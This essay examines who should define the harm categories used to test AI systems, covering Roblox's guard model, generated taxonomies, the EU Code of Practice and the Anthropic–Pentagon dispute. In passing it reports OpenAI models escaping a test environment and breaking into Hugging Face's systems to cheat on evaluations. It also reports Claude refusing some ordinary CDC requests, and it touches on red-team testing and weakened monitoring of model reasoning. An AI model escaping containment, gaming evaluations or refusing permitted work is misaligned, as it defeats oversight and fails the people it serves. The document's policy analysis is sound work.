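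Roblox's policy has 25 categories. Nandwana and colleagues, who work there, say their benchmark, RobloxGuard-Eval, covers 23. Their table of examples lists 22 kinds of violation plus "None", so the count of 23 probably includes "None".

Several of Roblox's categories, including child exploitation, self-harm, hate speech and intellectual property, would fit easily into AILuminate. Others reflect Roblox's audience and business. The company restricts profanity, religious content and discussion of sensitive real-world events. It also has rules on tipping, promotional offers, paid random items (where a player pays without knowing the prize) and directing users off the platform. It has no separate category for medical, legal or financial advice.

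The rule about leaving the platform can protect children, because strangers who want to abuse them often try to move the conversation to a place where moderators can't see it. The rule may also partly be a way to keep customers. ROOST, which now distributes some of Roblox's other safety tools, gives the example of "What school do you go to?" The question contains no personal data and would be small talk between adults, but a team that protects children would want to know about it.

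Nandwana and colleagues built the guard model by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on about 384,000 examples. A little over half came from three public datasets. For the rest, they gave Roblox's policy to a language model and had it write messages designed to get past the rules. Three other models generated replies, and LLM judges labelled those replies.

Nandwana and colleagues wanted a model that could apply a list of categories it had never seen. Each public dataset they used had its own categories, and they kept these separate instead of merging them into one list, so the model had to apply different lists during training. They also added written reasoning to many examples and varied the order in which the model gave its reasoning, verdict and category.

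The table gives F1 scores on Roblox's benchmark and on two public benchmarks not included in the training data. The second row is for a version that Nandwana and colleagues trained without the examples based on Roblox's policy.

| Model | RobloxGuard-Eval | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| Roblox Guard, public data only | 20.3% | 74.8% | 49.2% |
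| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% | 50.9% | 79.4% |

Llama Guard 3 does well on OpenAI's dataset but catches almost nothing on Roblox's. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the lists count as harm, since a model built around common harms is unlikely to flag profanity or tipping. This supports the case for custom lists, because a guard model's score on a general benchmark can be a very poor guide to how well it will apply a company's own rules.

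The second row gives less support to Roblox's claim that its model adapts to new lists. When the model was trained without Roblox's examples, so that Roblox's list really was new to it, the score fell to 20.3%. This version had a little over half as much training data, which may explain some of the fall, but its ToxicChat score dropped by only about four points. Nandwana and colleagues conclude that public datasets don't cover detailed company policies. That is fair, but the result also suggests that a small guard model can't apply an unfamiliar policy well just by reading it. GPT-4o's 66.3% suggests that stronger general-purpose models need less special training.

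The 79.6% provides very little evidence about several of the categories that make Roblox's list unusual, because the benchmark has so few examples of them. Of its 2,872 examples, 892 are violations, and just 37 of those cover spam, donations, misuse of Roblox's systems, scams, paid random items and two kinds of advertising. Only two of the 37 cover paid random items.

### Harm to people outside the company

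A deployer can understand its product perfectly and still have little reason to test for harm to other people. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes this as a market failure in online safety, in which a service may spend too little on preventing harmful content because it may not bear all the social costs. If the clinic's assistant tells a man when his ex-wife is seeing her doctor, it puts her in danger, and the clinic may never find out. This lack of incentive is a problem even if nobody deliberately leaves a harm off the list to improve a score.

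The method in *Measuring What Matters* gives people outside the organization little say in what counts as harm. The four teams that check the list all work for the organization, and Goh and colleagues don't ask for input from patients, customers or members of the public. *Measuring What Matters* also treats damage to the organization's reputation as a harm to prevent. In one example, a company wants its refund chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm because of liability, so the test would fail the chatbot even for a safe and kind answer. GovTech's political category also puts the organization's concerns first. It covers any discussion of Singapore's domestic politics, because a government chatbot has to appear neutral, but a citizen who asks for a summary of a parliamentary session might not see the answer as harmful.

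An organization that knows its product well may still write a poor policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products, but that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published six ready-made policies on teenagers' safety for developers to adapt, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals.

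Defenders of custom lists can reply that the law already protects many outsiders. The aerospace manufacturer doesn't fly on the planes, but it has strong reasons to prevent its part from causing a crash. The clinic has legal duties to the ex-wife if she is a patient. This is why Goh and colleagues tell organizations to start from existing laws and frameworks. They also say that a deployer's tests should supplement the developer's tests, not replace them, though they admit that their approach may shift some work away from developers.

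The reply is strong where a victim can identify the harm and hold somebody responsible, but much weaker where the harm is legal, spread over many people or hard to trace. For example, if a companion chatbot makes its users a little more isolated from their families, its deployer may never face any consequences.

Outside review could help with those cases. Outsiders can criticize a plain-language policy more easily than a classifier trained on thousands of labels, if the organization publishes the policy. But Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* finds that few deployers hire independent assessors. It attributes this to unclear expectations from regulators, limited awareness of what assessors offer, limited knowledge of new systems' risks, and worries about exposing proprietary systems. The Singapore pilot shows that some deployers will let outsiders test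 their systems. But a tester who works only from the deployer's list won't test for anything the deployer left off it.

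## The case for categories generated by a model

A language model could help an organization find gaps in its list. If the clinic's manager gave the model patient complaints, and several came from people who had turned up on days when nobody expected them, the model would probably propose a category for wrong bookings, which neither the clinic's first list nor AILuminate contains.

People who favor machine-generated taxonomies argue that a model can process far more material than a committee can, and can repeat the work a month later. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, say that expert lists take expensive consultation to write and update. Experts also rely on academic papers and news reports, which may record a harm late or describe it differently from the people it affected. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, object that organizations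 invent their taxonomies independently, without basing them on the laws and codes of conduct that apply in each industry. Those documents are scattered across many websites and formats, so collecting them by hand is slow.

The savings can be large. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, cite a software engineering team that spent 328 person-hours building two taxonomies from 687 items. The automated methods they tested took minutes to hours. Rowe and colleagues paid $3,515 in model fees to process 5.7 million social media posts, and only $127 of that went on generating the final list and sorting posts into it. (These fees don't include the time that researchers spent writing instructions and checking results.)

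### A list generated from an agent's tools

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI agents, can generate a list of actions that a particular agent must not take. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* describes the process:

1. The developer names the agent. Foundry generates a taxonomy of prohibited actions from the agent and the descriptions of its tools.
2. A person reviews the taxonomy, edits it if necessary and confirms it.
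3. Foundry uses the confirmed taxonomy to write test prompts and sends them to the agent.
4. An automated evaluator checks the agent's replies and its use of tools against the same taxonomy.
5. Foundry reports the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the total. This is a violation rate under another name.

According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the taxonomy has three classes. Prohibited actions, such as social scoring, are never acceptable. High-risk actions, such as financial transactions and medical decisions, need a person's approval. Irreversible actions, such as deleting files, need disclosure and confirmation.

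For the clinic, Foundry might treat canceling an appointment as irreversible, since another patient could take the slot within minutes. The assistant would then fail the test if it canceled without asking the patient to confirm. A benchmark like AILuminate can't test for this because it grades only what a chatbot writes.

The list would probably miss the cancer follow-up booked for the wrong month, however, because the assistant is allowed to book appointments and just did it badly. Foundry has a separate test of whether an agent achieves the user's goal and follows the right procedure, which might catch the error. But Foundry can currently test only agents built on Foundry that use Microsoft's Azure tools. If the clinic's booking software came from another company, the clinic couldn't use either test.

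It's also unclear how much of the list comes from the product description. Microsoft (2025) calls the generated list a "base template taxonomy" and says a person must confirm it so that the tests reflect the organization's own policies. Some entries are defaults based on regulation, such as a ban on social scoring, which has little to do with a booking assistant. Microsoft recommends keeping these defaults but says in a disclaimer that the taxonomy is illustrative, not exhaustive, and not a statement of Microsoft policy. The customer remains responsible for obeying the law. In practice, Foundry generates the first draft, and the person who confirms it becomes responsible for what it says.

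Microsoft's documentation doesn't report how many important actions the generated lists miss. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) offers some evidence from a similar method, in which language models played stakeholders in an AI product and brainstormed risks from a description of it. The researchers compared the risks generated by this method and two simpler systems with risks that practitioners had written. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44%, matched at least one generated risk.

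The other 56% don't necessarily make the generated lists worse, since the systems may have found real risks the practitioners missed. But an organization using only the generated list would have lost more than half of what its own experts could have told it.

### Rules extracted from 150 policies

Kang and colleagues used models to turn more than 150 policy documents into over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. The documents cover social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. AIR 2024 was compiled by hand to avoid invented entries, but Kang and colleagues accepted the risk of such entries to cover many more documents.

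An AI agent searched for the policies online and worked through each document from its table of contents, following links to related sections. GPT-4o then extracted a numbered list of prohibited actions. Following a second set of instructions, it split rules that contained several ideas, merged rules with the same meaning, grouped the results into categories and standardized the wording. For example, a social media category on child sexual exploitation contains a rule against posting or seeking abuse material, including fictional and AI-generated depictions.

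The researchers instructed GPT-4o not to omit any safety concept or leave any duplicates, but they don't describe anyone comparing the extracted rules with the original documents to check that it had complied. They call the result "human-auditable", so someone could still make that comparison. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, and checking a sample by hand would show how many they make.

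For finance and law, Kang and colleagues used a different model, o4-mini, and gave it the policies two pages at a time. They told it to extract only malicious, illegal or unethical uses, such as insider trading or forging evidence, and to skip rules about routine compliance and negligence. The resulting list covers a customer who asks for help with fraud, but not a chatbot that carelessly gives a customer the wrong tax deadline. The policies may well have mentioned careless errors, but the researchers' instructions excluded them, so whoever writes the instructions can decide what counts as harm even when a model writes the list.

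Kang and colleagues then had models write more than 100,000 examples, roughly half of them safe, and tested 19 guard models on them. Many of the safe examples were unsafe ones changed slightly to make the intention harmless, so the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The table gives F1 scores for six of the guard models.

| Guard model | Social media messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
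|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1% | 67.9% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7% | 64.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% | 56.5% | 89.1% |
| WildGuard | 76.0% | 56.6% | 86.5% | 76.4% | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76.8% | 50.8% | 85.9% | 71.0% | 49.0% | 83.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

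No guard model was best in every area, and scores varied widely by category even within social media. On rules taken from Instagram, the 19 models averaged 71.5% for hate speech but 27.3% for misrepresenting one's identity. Across the social media tests, they missed about half of the violations on average.

Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that existing guard models leave out risks that real policies name. They are probably right about the lowest scores. A filter built to catch hate and violence is not designed to flag insider trading, just as Llama Guard 3 was not designed to flag tipping on Roblox.

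The middling scores are harder to interpret. If half the examples are unsafe, a guard that flags everything scores about 67%. Only one of the 19 models beat that on the EU AI Act, and none did on code. The guard models may be poor at these subjects, but some labels may also be wrong, because a model that tries to make an unsafe request harmless with a few small edits won't always succeed.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. Like AIR 2024, their list contains only what somebody has already thought to prohibit.

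### Complaints on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, who did their research at Google, wanted to find harms that no policy had named yet. They collected 5.7 million posts that people had written on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They used one of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, at every stage:

1. The model picked out about 575,000 posts that described a harm or worry connected with AI.
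2. It labeled each post with details such as who was affected and how serious the author thought the problem was, then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
3. It extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", for a total of 1.6 million.
4. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, and repeated the merging until 43,000 remained.
5. It organized the 20,000 most common concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and wrote a definition for each.
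6. It sorted the original posts into the finished categories. One post could go into several.

In one sample of 100 posts that the researchers checked by hand, the filter found 97% of the posts about AI harm, but 30% of those it selected were not about AI harm. They had set the filter to be generous because they preferred including irrelevant posts to missing harms.

The 97% is probably too high for the full collection, because the filter had selected half of the posts in the sample but only about one in ten in the full collection. The reviewers found one wrongly rejected post among the 50 rejected ones they checked. If that rate held for all 5.2 million rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found roughly 80% of them. One post is a very weak basis for this estimate, but the calculation shows that a filter can do well on a balanced sample and still miss many relevant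 posts.

Some of the categories are familiar, such as privacy violations, scams and false statements presented as fact, but the subcategories are more distinctive. One covers the algorithms that manage delivery drivers and other gig workers. A driver who accepted an order at 2:45 complained that the app set a pickup deadline of 2:43 and then recorded the pickup as late. Another covers grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. About 8,500 posts fell into this subcategory, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good.

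Rowe and colleagues say the effects of these changes were visible in the data within days, much faster than experts could revise a taxonomy. But they found the peaks by looking back over 18 months, so they haven't shown that a team running the system in August 2025 would have recognized grief as a new kind of harm that week.

### What Reddit users and experts each left out

Two of the researchers compared their Reddit list with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository's expert taxonomy. They judged that the list fully covered 13, partly covered eight and did not cover three. They had agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussing their disagreements.

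The three missing subdomains were concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Among the eight partial matches, MIT's taxonomy includes weapons development, where the Reddit list has only cyberattacks. It also includes the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its answers, while the nearest Reddit categories concern unexplained account bans and surprise bills.

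MIT's taxonomy, in turn, had no specific entries for how algorithms treat gig workers, training on customers' data without proper consent, the extra work caused by adopting AI too early, or grief over a lost companion. It had one broad entry for privacy leaks, where the Reddit list had four subcategories. These distinctions are useful to a tester because a chatbot that reveals one user's data to another needs a different fix from a settings page that switches data collection back on after every update.

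Rowe and colleagues write that their taxonomy "reliably covers established expert-defined risks". That seems generous, because 11 of the 24 subdomains had only a partial match or none. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because Gemini's training data probably included expert lists of AI risks. Rowe and colleagues didn't give Gemini such a list when it built the taxonomy, but they had drawn on earlier categorizations to design the labels for step 2, which helped shape the summaries.

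The gaps follow partly from the method. Rowe and colleagues found posts about the missing subjects, but too few to form separate categories. Because the system kept the most common concepts, a frequent annoyance was more likely to reach the list than a rare disaster. In the final sorting, 99,458 posts went under minor annoyances and 5,393 under severe mental health crises and self-harm. The list has no category for child sexual exploitation or for chemical and biological weapons, so an organization that used only this list would have no reason to test for either.

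Who uses Reddit also affects which harms appear. Rowe and colleagues note that the site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and people can't post about harms they never learn about.

### Would a second run produce the same list?

If a model produced very different categories each time, an organization's safety score would depend on which version it happened to keep. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of this for harm taxonomies. Rowe and colleagues leave comparisons between models and instructions to future work. Their cost figures show that they also generated categories from 12 months of posts, but they don't report how these differed from the categories based on 18 months.

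The closest evidence comes from software engineering. Nakashima and colleagues took eight taxonomies built by human experts and generated new ones from the same material. They used two methods, each with five language models. One method, TnT-LLM, summarizes every item and then repeatedly proposes and revises categories. The other, CLIMB, groups similar items and then names the groups.

Each score is the share of the experts' categories that had an approximate match in the generated list. TnT-LLM scored between 0.87 and 0.90 depending on the model, and CLIMB between 0.77 and 0.85. Nakashima and colleagues call these results stable, but similar scores don't show that the lists were the same. Two models could each recover 88% of the experts' categories, miss different ones and add different extras. The measure also doesn't penalize unnecessary categories, and TnT-LLM tended to produce too many.

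They also tested whether the lists were clear enough to use by asking several language models to sort the same items independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was between 0.57 and 0.65 for TnT-LLM and between 0.49 and 0.59 for CLIMB, and it tended to be lower for the finer subcategories. Low agreement would be a problem for a safety test because two judges could count different replies as violations under the same policy.

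People had trouble applying the Reddit categories too. Two researchers independently checked 129 labels that Gemini had assigned and agreed on 72% of them. After resolving their disagreements, they judged 89% of the labels correct.

CLIMB did worse when choosing the right category took technical reasoning beyond the words in the material. Harms may be hard to categorize for the same reason. A patient who writes "I sat in the waiting room for an hour and nobody had my name" may be describing a booking error by the assistant, a receptionist's mistake, or a visit to the wrong clinic. A model that groups complaints by their wording could file all three under waiting times.

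### When one model does every job

A generated list is harder to check when the same model also writes the tests and grades the answers. In POLY-GUARD's finance section, o4-mini extracted the rules, wrote the safe and unsafe requests, reworded the unsafe ones to sound innocent and produced the replies. If o4-mini got a rule wrong, its examples probably repeated the mistake, and a guard model that applied the real rule would have lost marks.

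Microsoft doesn't say whether a single model performs every step in Foundry, but the taxonomy has a similar effect because it determines both what Foundry tests and what the evaluator counts as a violation. If the taxonomy omits a dangerous action, Foundry is unlikely to provoke it, and the evaluator may not count it if it happens anyway. Microsoft also warns that its evaluators, which are generative models, can raise false alarms, and advises people to review results before acting on them.

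Using a different model as the judge would help with grading errors, although models trained on similar data may share the same gaps. Rowe and colleagues' hand checks are better protection because people read a sample at almost every stage. But most of those checks show whether the model handled a post correctly, not whether the list lacks a category. The 21,629 posts that Gemini filed under "Other" would be a good place to look for missing categories, although many are probably irrelevant posts that the filter let through.

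Foundry relies on the person who confirms the list to notice what is missing, which is difficult because the screen shows only the proposed categories. A busy clinic manager who sees 15 sensible entries will probably confirm them, and could also delete an awkward one. Microsoft's process requires someone to confirm the list, but it doesn't require that person to know the product or consult anybody who uses it.

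A simple improvement would be to have reviewers write their own list before they see the model's. The practitioners in the brainstorming study named many risks that had no match in the generated lists, so the two lists together would probably cover more than either alone. At the clinic, the receptionists could spend half an hour writing down the worst mistakes they have seen with appointments. They would probably think of the cancer follow-up, but they might not think of the man who asks when his ex-wife is seeing her doctor. If she never learns that the assistant told him, she won't complain, so the case won't be in the manager's folder either.

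## The case for a minimum set from outside the company

The main argument for a common minimum, a set of categories that every organization must keep, is that it would cover harms an organization overlooks. If an outside body required every AI product to have a privacy category, the clinic would have to test whether its assistant reveals other people's appointments, even though the ex-wife never complained and no receptionist thought of her. The clinic could still add a category for wrong bookings, and Roblox one for tipping, but neither could drop privacy because the tests were expensive or the results embarrassing.

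Category names alone are not enough, however. If the clinic could define privacy violations as only the leaking of card numbers, the ex-wife would be no safer. Whoever sets the minimum therefore has to decide whether to fix the definitions, tests and pass mark too. Fixing more of these makes the minimum harder to evade, but it also makes the minimum a poor fit for more products, as AILuminate's rule about disclaimers is for the clinic.

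Supporters of a minimum also disagree about who should write it. One candidate is MLCommons, which offers 10 of AILuminate's 12 categories as a minimum for every chatbot. The others are regulators, trade associations, the companies that supply the models, and the people AI systems affect.

### What the EU fixes and what it leaves open

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already sets a partial minimum for the most powerful models. The Code is voluntary, but signing it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures.

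According to CSET, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers compile the list of these other risks themselves, starting from broad types of risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

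The table, based on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, shows how much developers still decide.

| Question | What the Code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | The four named risks and a search for others | Which other risks its model poses |
| How serious is each level of risk? | Written tiers, with a justification | Where each tier begins |
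| How much risk is acceptable? | Written criteria, with a justification | The criteria |
| When do tests take place? | Light tests throughout the model's life and a full assessment before release | What triggers the light tests |
| Do outsiders influence the release? | A description of whether and how they do | Whether to give them any influence |

Two developers could therefore both assess the hacking risk, as the Code requires, and accept very different amounts of it. The Code names four risk categories and requires developers to write down how much risk they will accept, but they still choose the amount, just as the clinic's manager picks the 5%.

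The Code also applies to very few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the chapter on safety. The clinic is not one of them, though the developer of its model might be. None of the four named risks covers a leaked appointment or a cancer follow-up booked for the wrong month. Those omissions are reasonable in rules about disasters, but a clinic's patients would need a different minimum.

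### Making developers explain their judgments

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer can satisfy the Code and still disclose little about its reasons. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish and maintain its own taxonomy that lists decisions rather than harms. It would cover the steps in a model's life where a developer can't avoid a value judgment, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each step, the developer would report what it decided and on what principles.

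Martino Lena gives three examples, the first from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task in a capability test, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice errs toward overstating the danger. Martino Lena calls it defensible, but objects that readers of the report can't tell this choice about which error is worse from a technical detail.

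In the same report, OpenAI said monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better experiments could measure how much monitoring has deteriorated, but they couldn't settle what level is acceptable.

In the last example, Anthropic's management decided not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that regulators shouldn't have to rely on its good faith.

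The proposal asks developers to disclose these choices but doesn't tell them what to choose. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. Instead, the AI Office would compare developers' answers and challenge the companies that are outliers.

Reporting against the new taxonomy would reveal a lot, but it wouldn't set a minimum list of harms that developers must test for. A developer could report that it never tested for privacy harms, give a poor reason, and still meet the requirement. Martino Lena criticizes the Code for leaving developers to judge what counts as an adequate justification. The new taxonomy wouldn't change that, because it would only specify where they must give one.

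Even so, disclosure can be uncomfortable. Under a similar rule, the clinic's manager would have to write down that a rude reply counts as much as a mishandled suicide threat, and would probably change the weighting before anyone read it.

### Letting affected people help write the list

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue from human rights that public debate should focus on what AI is doing to people and their rights now, but instead treats risk as a property of models. In their view, no taxonomy is neutral, because each one comes from an institution with its own incentives. A company's list serves its operations and its dealings with regulators, and publishing it can also influence which risks the public thinks are important. Words like "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical repairs and away from who is responsible and what the victim is owed.

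One of their examples is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, to get data for cheating on evaluations. News reports described a rogue or out-of-control AI. An outside investigation excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions that contributed to the incident. OpenAI later acknowledged that a team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. A taxonomy with an entry for "loss of control" would record what the models did but might leave out the people who configured the test.

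At the clinic, this approach would start with the ex-wife's right to privacy. Whether or not she was a patient, she would have a claim to an explanation and a remedy, neither of which she gets from a violation rate of 3%. But somebody would still have to turn that right into test cases by deciding which questions about an appointment the assistant may answer, and for whom.

The Council of Europe deals with this partly by requiring a process. HUDERIA, its method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is guidance that countries may adapt or replace, but countries that join its AI treaty must still meet the treaty's baseline for managing risks and impacts. This resembles a common minimum with local additions, except that the minimum is a set of duties to assess and manage risks, not a list of forbidden outputs.

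In Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), Pistilli and Kaffee make a related case for writing the lists in public. They welcomed OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard because developers can adapt it to their own policies, but noted that OpenAI had not published the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. They argue that when a few companies write the rules in private, the same blind spots spread everywhere, and users can't see or contest them. They want shared taxonomies of risk and well-being, "not private policy silos", as well as public registries of safeguards and tests that ordinary people help to run.

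Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in open safety tools, but the point about OpenAI's private policies is still valid. Pistilli and Kaffee's proposal doesn't explain who would decide when people disagree, for example if parents wanted Roblox to forbid more than its teenage players did.

Developers, civil society groups and independent experts contributed to the EU Code during the nine months of drafting. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, hundreds of people participated, and the chairs revised the text after each round of comments.

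The third draft, published in March 2025, moved fundamental rights to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Civil society groups objected in a joint letter published by the digital rights organization CDT (2025). They said the draft mentioned fundamental rights for information only and departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to those rights.

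In the final version, developers are expected to look for systemic risks to fundamental rights, but these are still not among the four risks that every developer must assess. The groups got part of what they wanted, although their letter may not have been the reason. The process also favored people whose jobs let them follow an EU working group for nine months, which would rule out most of the clinic's patients.

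A one-day hackathon that ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held in San Francisco on December 8, 2025, had a similar limitation. Teams wrote policies, tested models and worked on real applications. Chang, Shen and Jernite report that the participants included technology companies, nonprofits and academics. An event like this can produce better tools, but it reveals little about what the people affected would put on a list of harms.

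### When the supplier sets the limits

Model suppliers already set a minimum through their usage policies, and the clinic had to accept such a policy to get its assistant. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows what can happen when a customer refuses.

The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using a government version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the department a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every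 restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic argued partly from its training and testing of Claude, which led it to believe that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and might collect more information about Americans than the user intended when used for surveillance. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still do serious harm.

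Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. This argument is also serious, because the department answers to an elected president, Congress and the courts, whereas Anthropic is unelected. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

A supplier's limits can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

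Anthropic did not comply with the department's demand by the deadline of February 27, 2026. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On August 27, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and made the designation without a proper basis.

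Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the ruling and that Anthropic was fighting a separate designation in another court. In April, that court had declined to suspend the designation. *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI.

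The August ruling left open who should set the limits, because nobody disputed that the department could choose another vendor. By June 2026, according to MeriTalk, the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to Anthropic's competitors. Even while the department used Claude, the limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

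A supplier's minimum set of safety categories is weakest against a large customer that can switch suppliers. It probably works better against a clinic, which has little bargaining power, but the clinic could also switch to a less demanding supplier. If a rule bound every supplier to the same minimum, customers could not avoid it by switching.

### Advertising's shared floor

The advertising industry tried to write such a rule for itself. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed the Christchurch mosque shootings on Facebook. Marketing Week's *WFA makes ‘difficult decision’ to discontinue GARM following X lawsuit* reports that more than 100 companies joined, including advertisers, agencies and platforms. The members wanted common definitions and measures, with independent verification.

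GARM combined a fixed minimum with room for individual choice. Its Brand Safety Floor described content that no advertisement should appear beside. Its Brand Suitability Framework described levels of risk for content above the floor, and each advertiser decided how much risk to accept. A toy company could avoid violent news reports while a newspaper advertised next to them. Google's *Coming soon*, a notice to users of its ad-buying software, describes a similar choice, in which advertisers pick the content setting that best fits their brand.

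GARM's own figures, reported by Legal Dive, show the share of ads running near harmful content falling from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023, but they don't show how much of the fall GARM caused. Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM* says researchers found in August 2024 that many member brands were still buying ads that breached GARM's minimum standard, even with screening software from approved vendors. If members can breach a minimum without noticing, it needs better checks.

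That same week, GARM closed. X, Elon Musk's social media company, had sued the federation and several advertisers, accusing them of organizing an illegal boycott. Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* that GARM closed because it could not afford to fight the case. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because X had not shown any harm of the kind that antitrust law covers (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). The federation nevertheless settled with X that July and agreed not to revive GARM or start anything similar (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026).

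The FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, went further. With eight states, it accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of using GARM and another trade body to impose common safety standards. It objected especially to a "misinformation" category, which it said had cut off advertising money for disfavored political views. It also argued that a shared minimum deprived advertisers of standards tailored to their needs, which is close to the usual argument for organization-specific taxonomies. The agencies accepted orders that bar them from agreeing on common brand safety standards, and a court approved them.

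The judge dismissed one case and the agencies settled the other, so neither produced a ruling that the floor was illegal. An AI safety benchmark also differs from GARM, because a company can publish a poor grade without its customers having agreed to stop buying. But if AI companies agreed to refuse customers who fell below a common minimum, they might face a similar complaint, at least in the US. A minimum set by law would avoid that problem, but GARM's history suggests that the dispute over contested categories would continue in politics.

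### Governments have interests too

A government that writes the list can also remove things from it. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and climate change from its main guide to managing AI risks. The plan presented this as protecting free speech and keeping ideology out of AI. People who think governments shouldn't judge what is true may find it reasonable to remove misinformation. But the instruction was about political priorities, and the plan offered no evidence that the harms had become less common or less serious.

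NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. A notice on the website for its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) repeats it, but in August 2026, more than a year later, the notice still described a revised version as "in progress".

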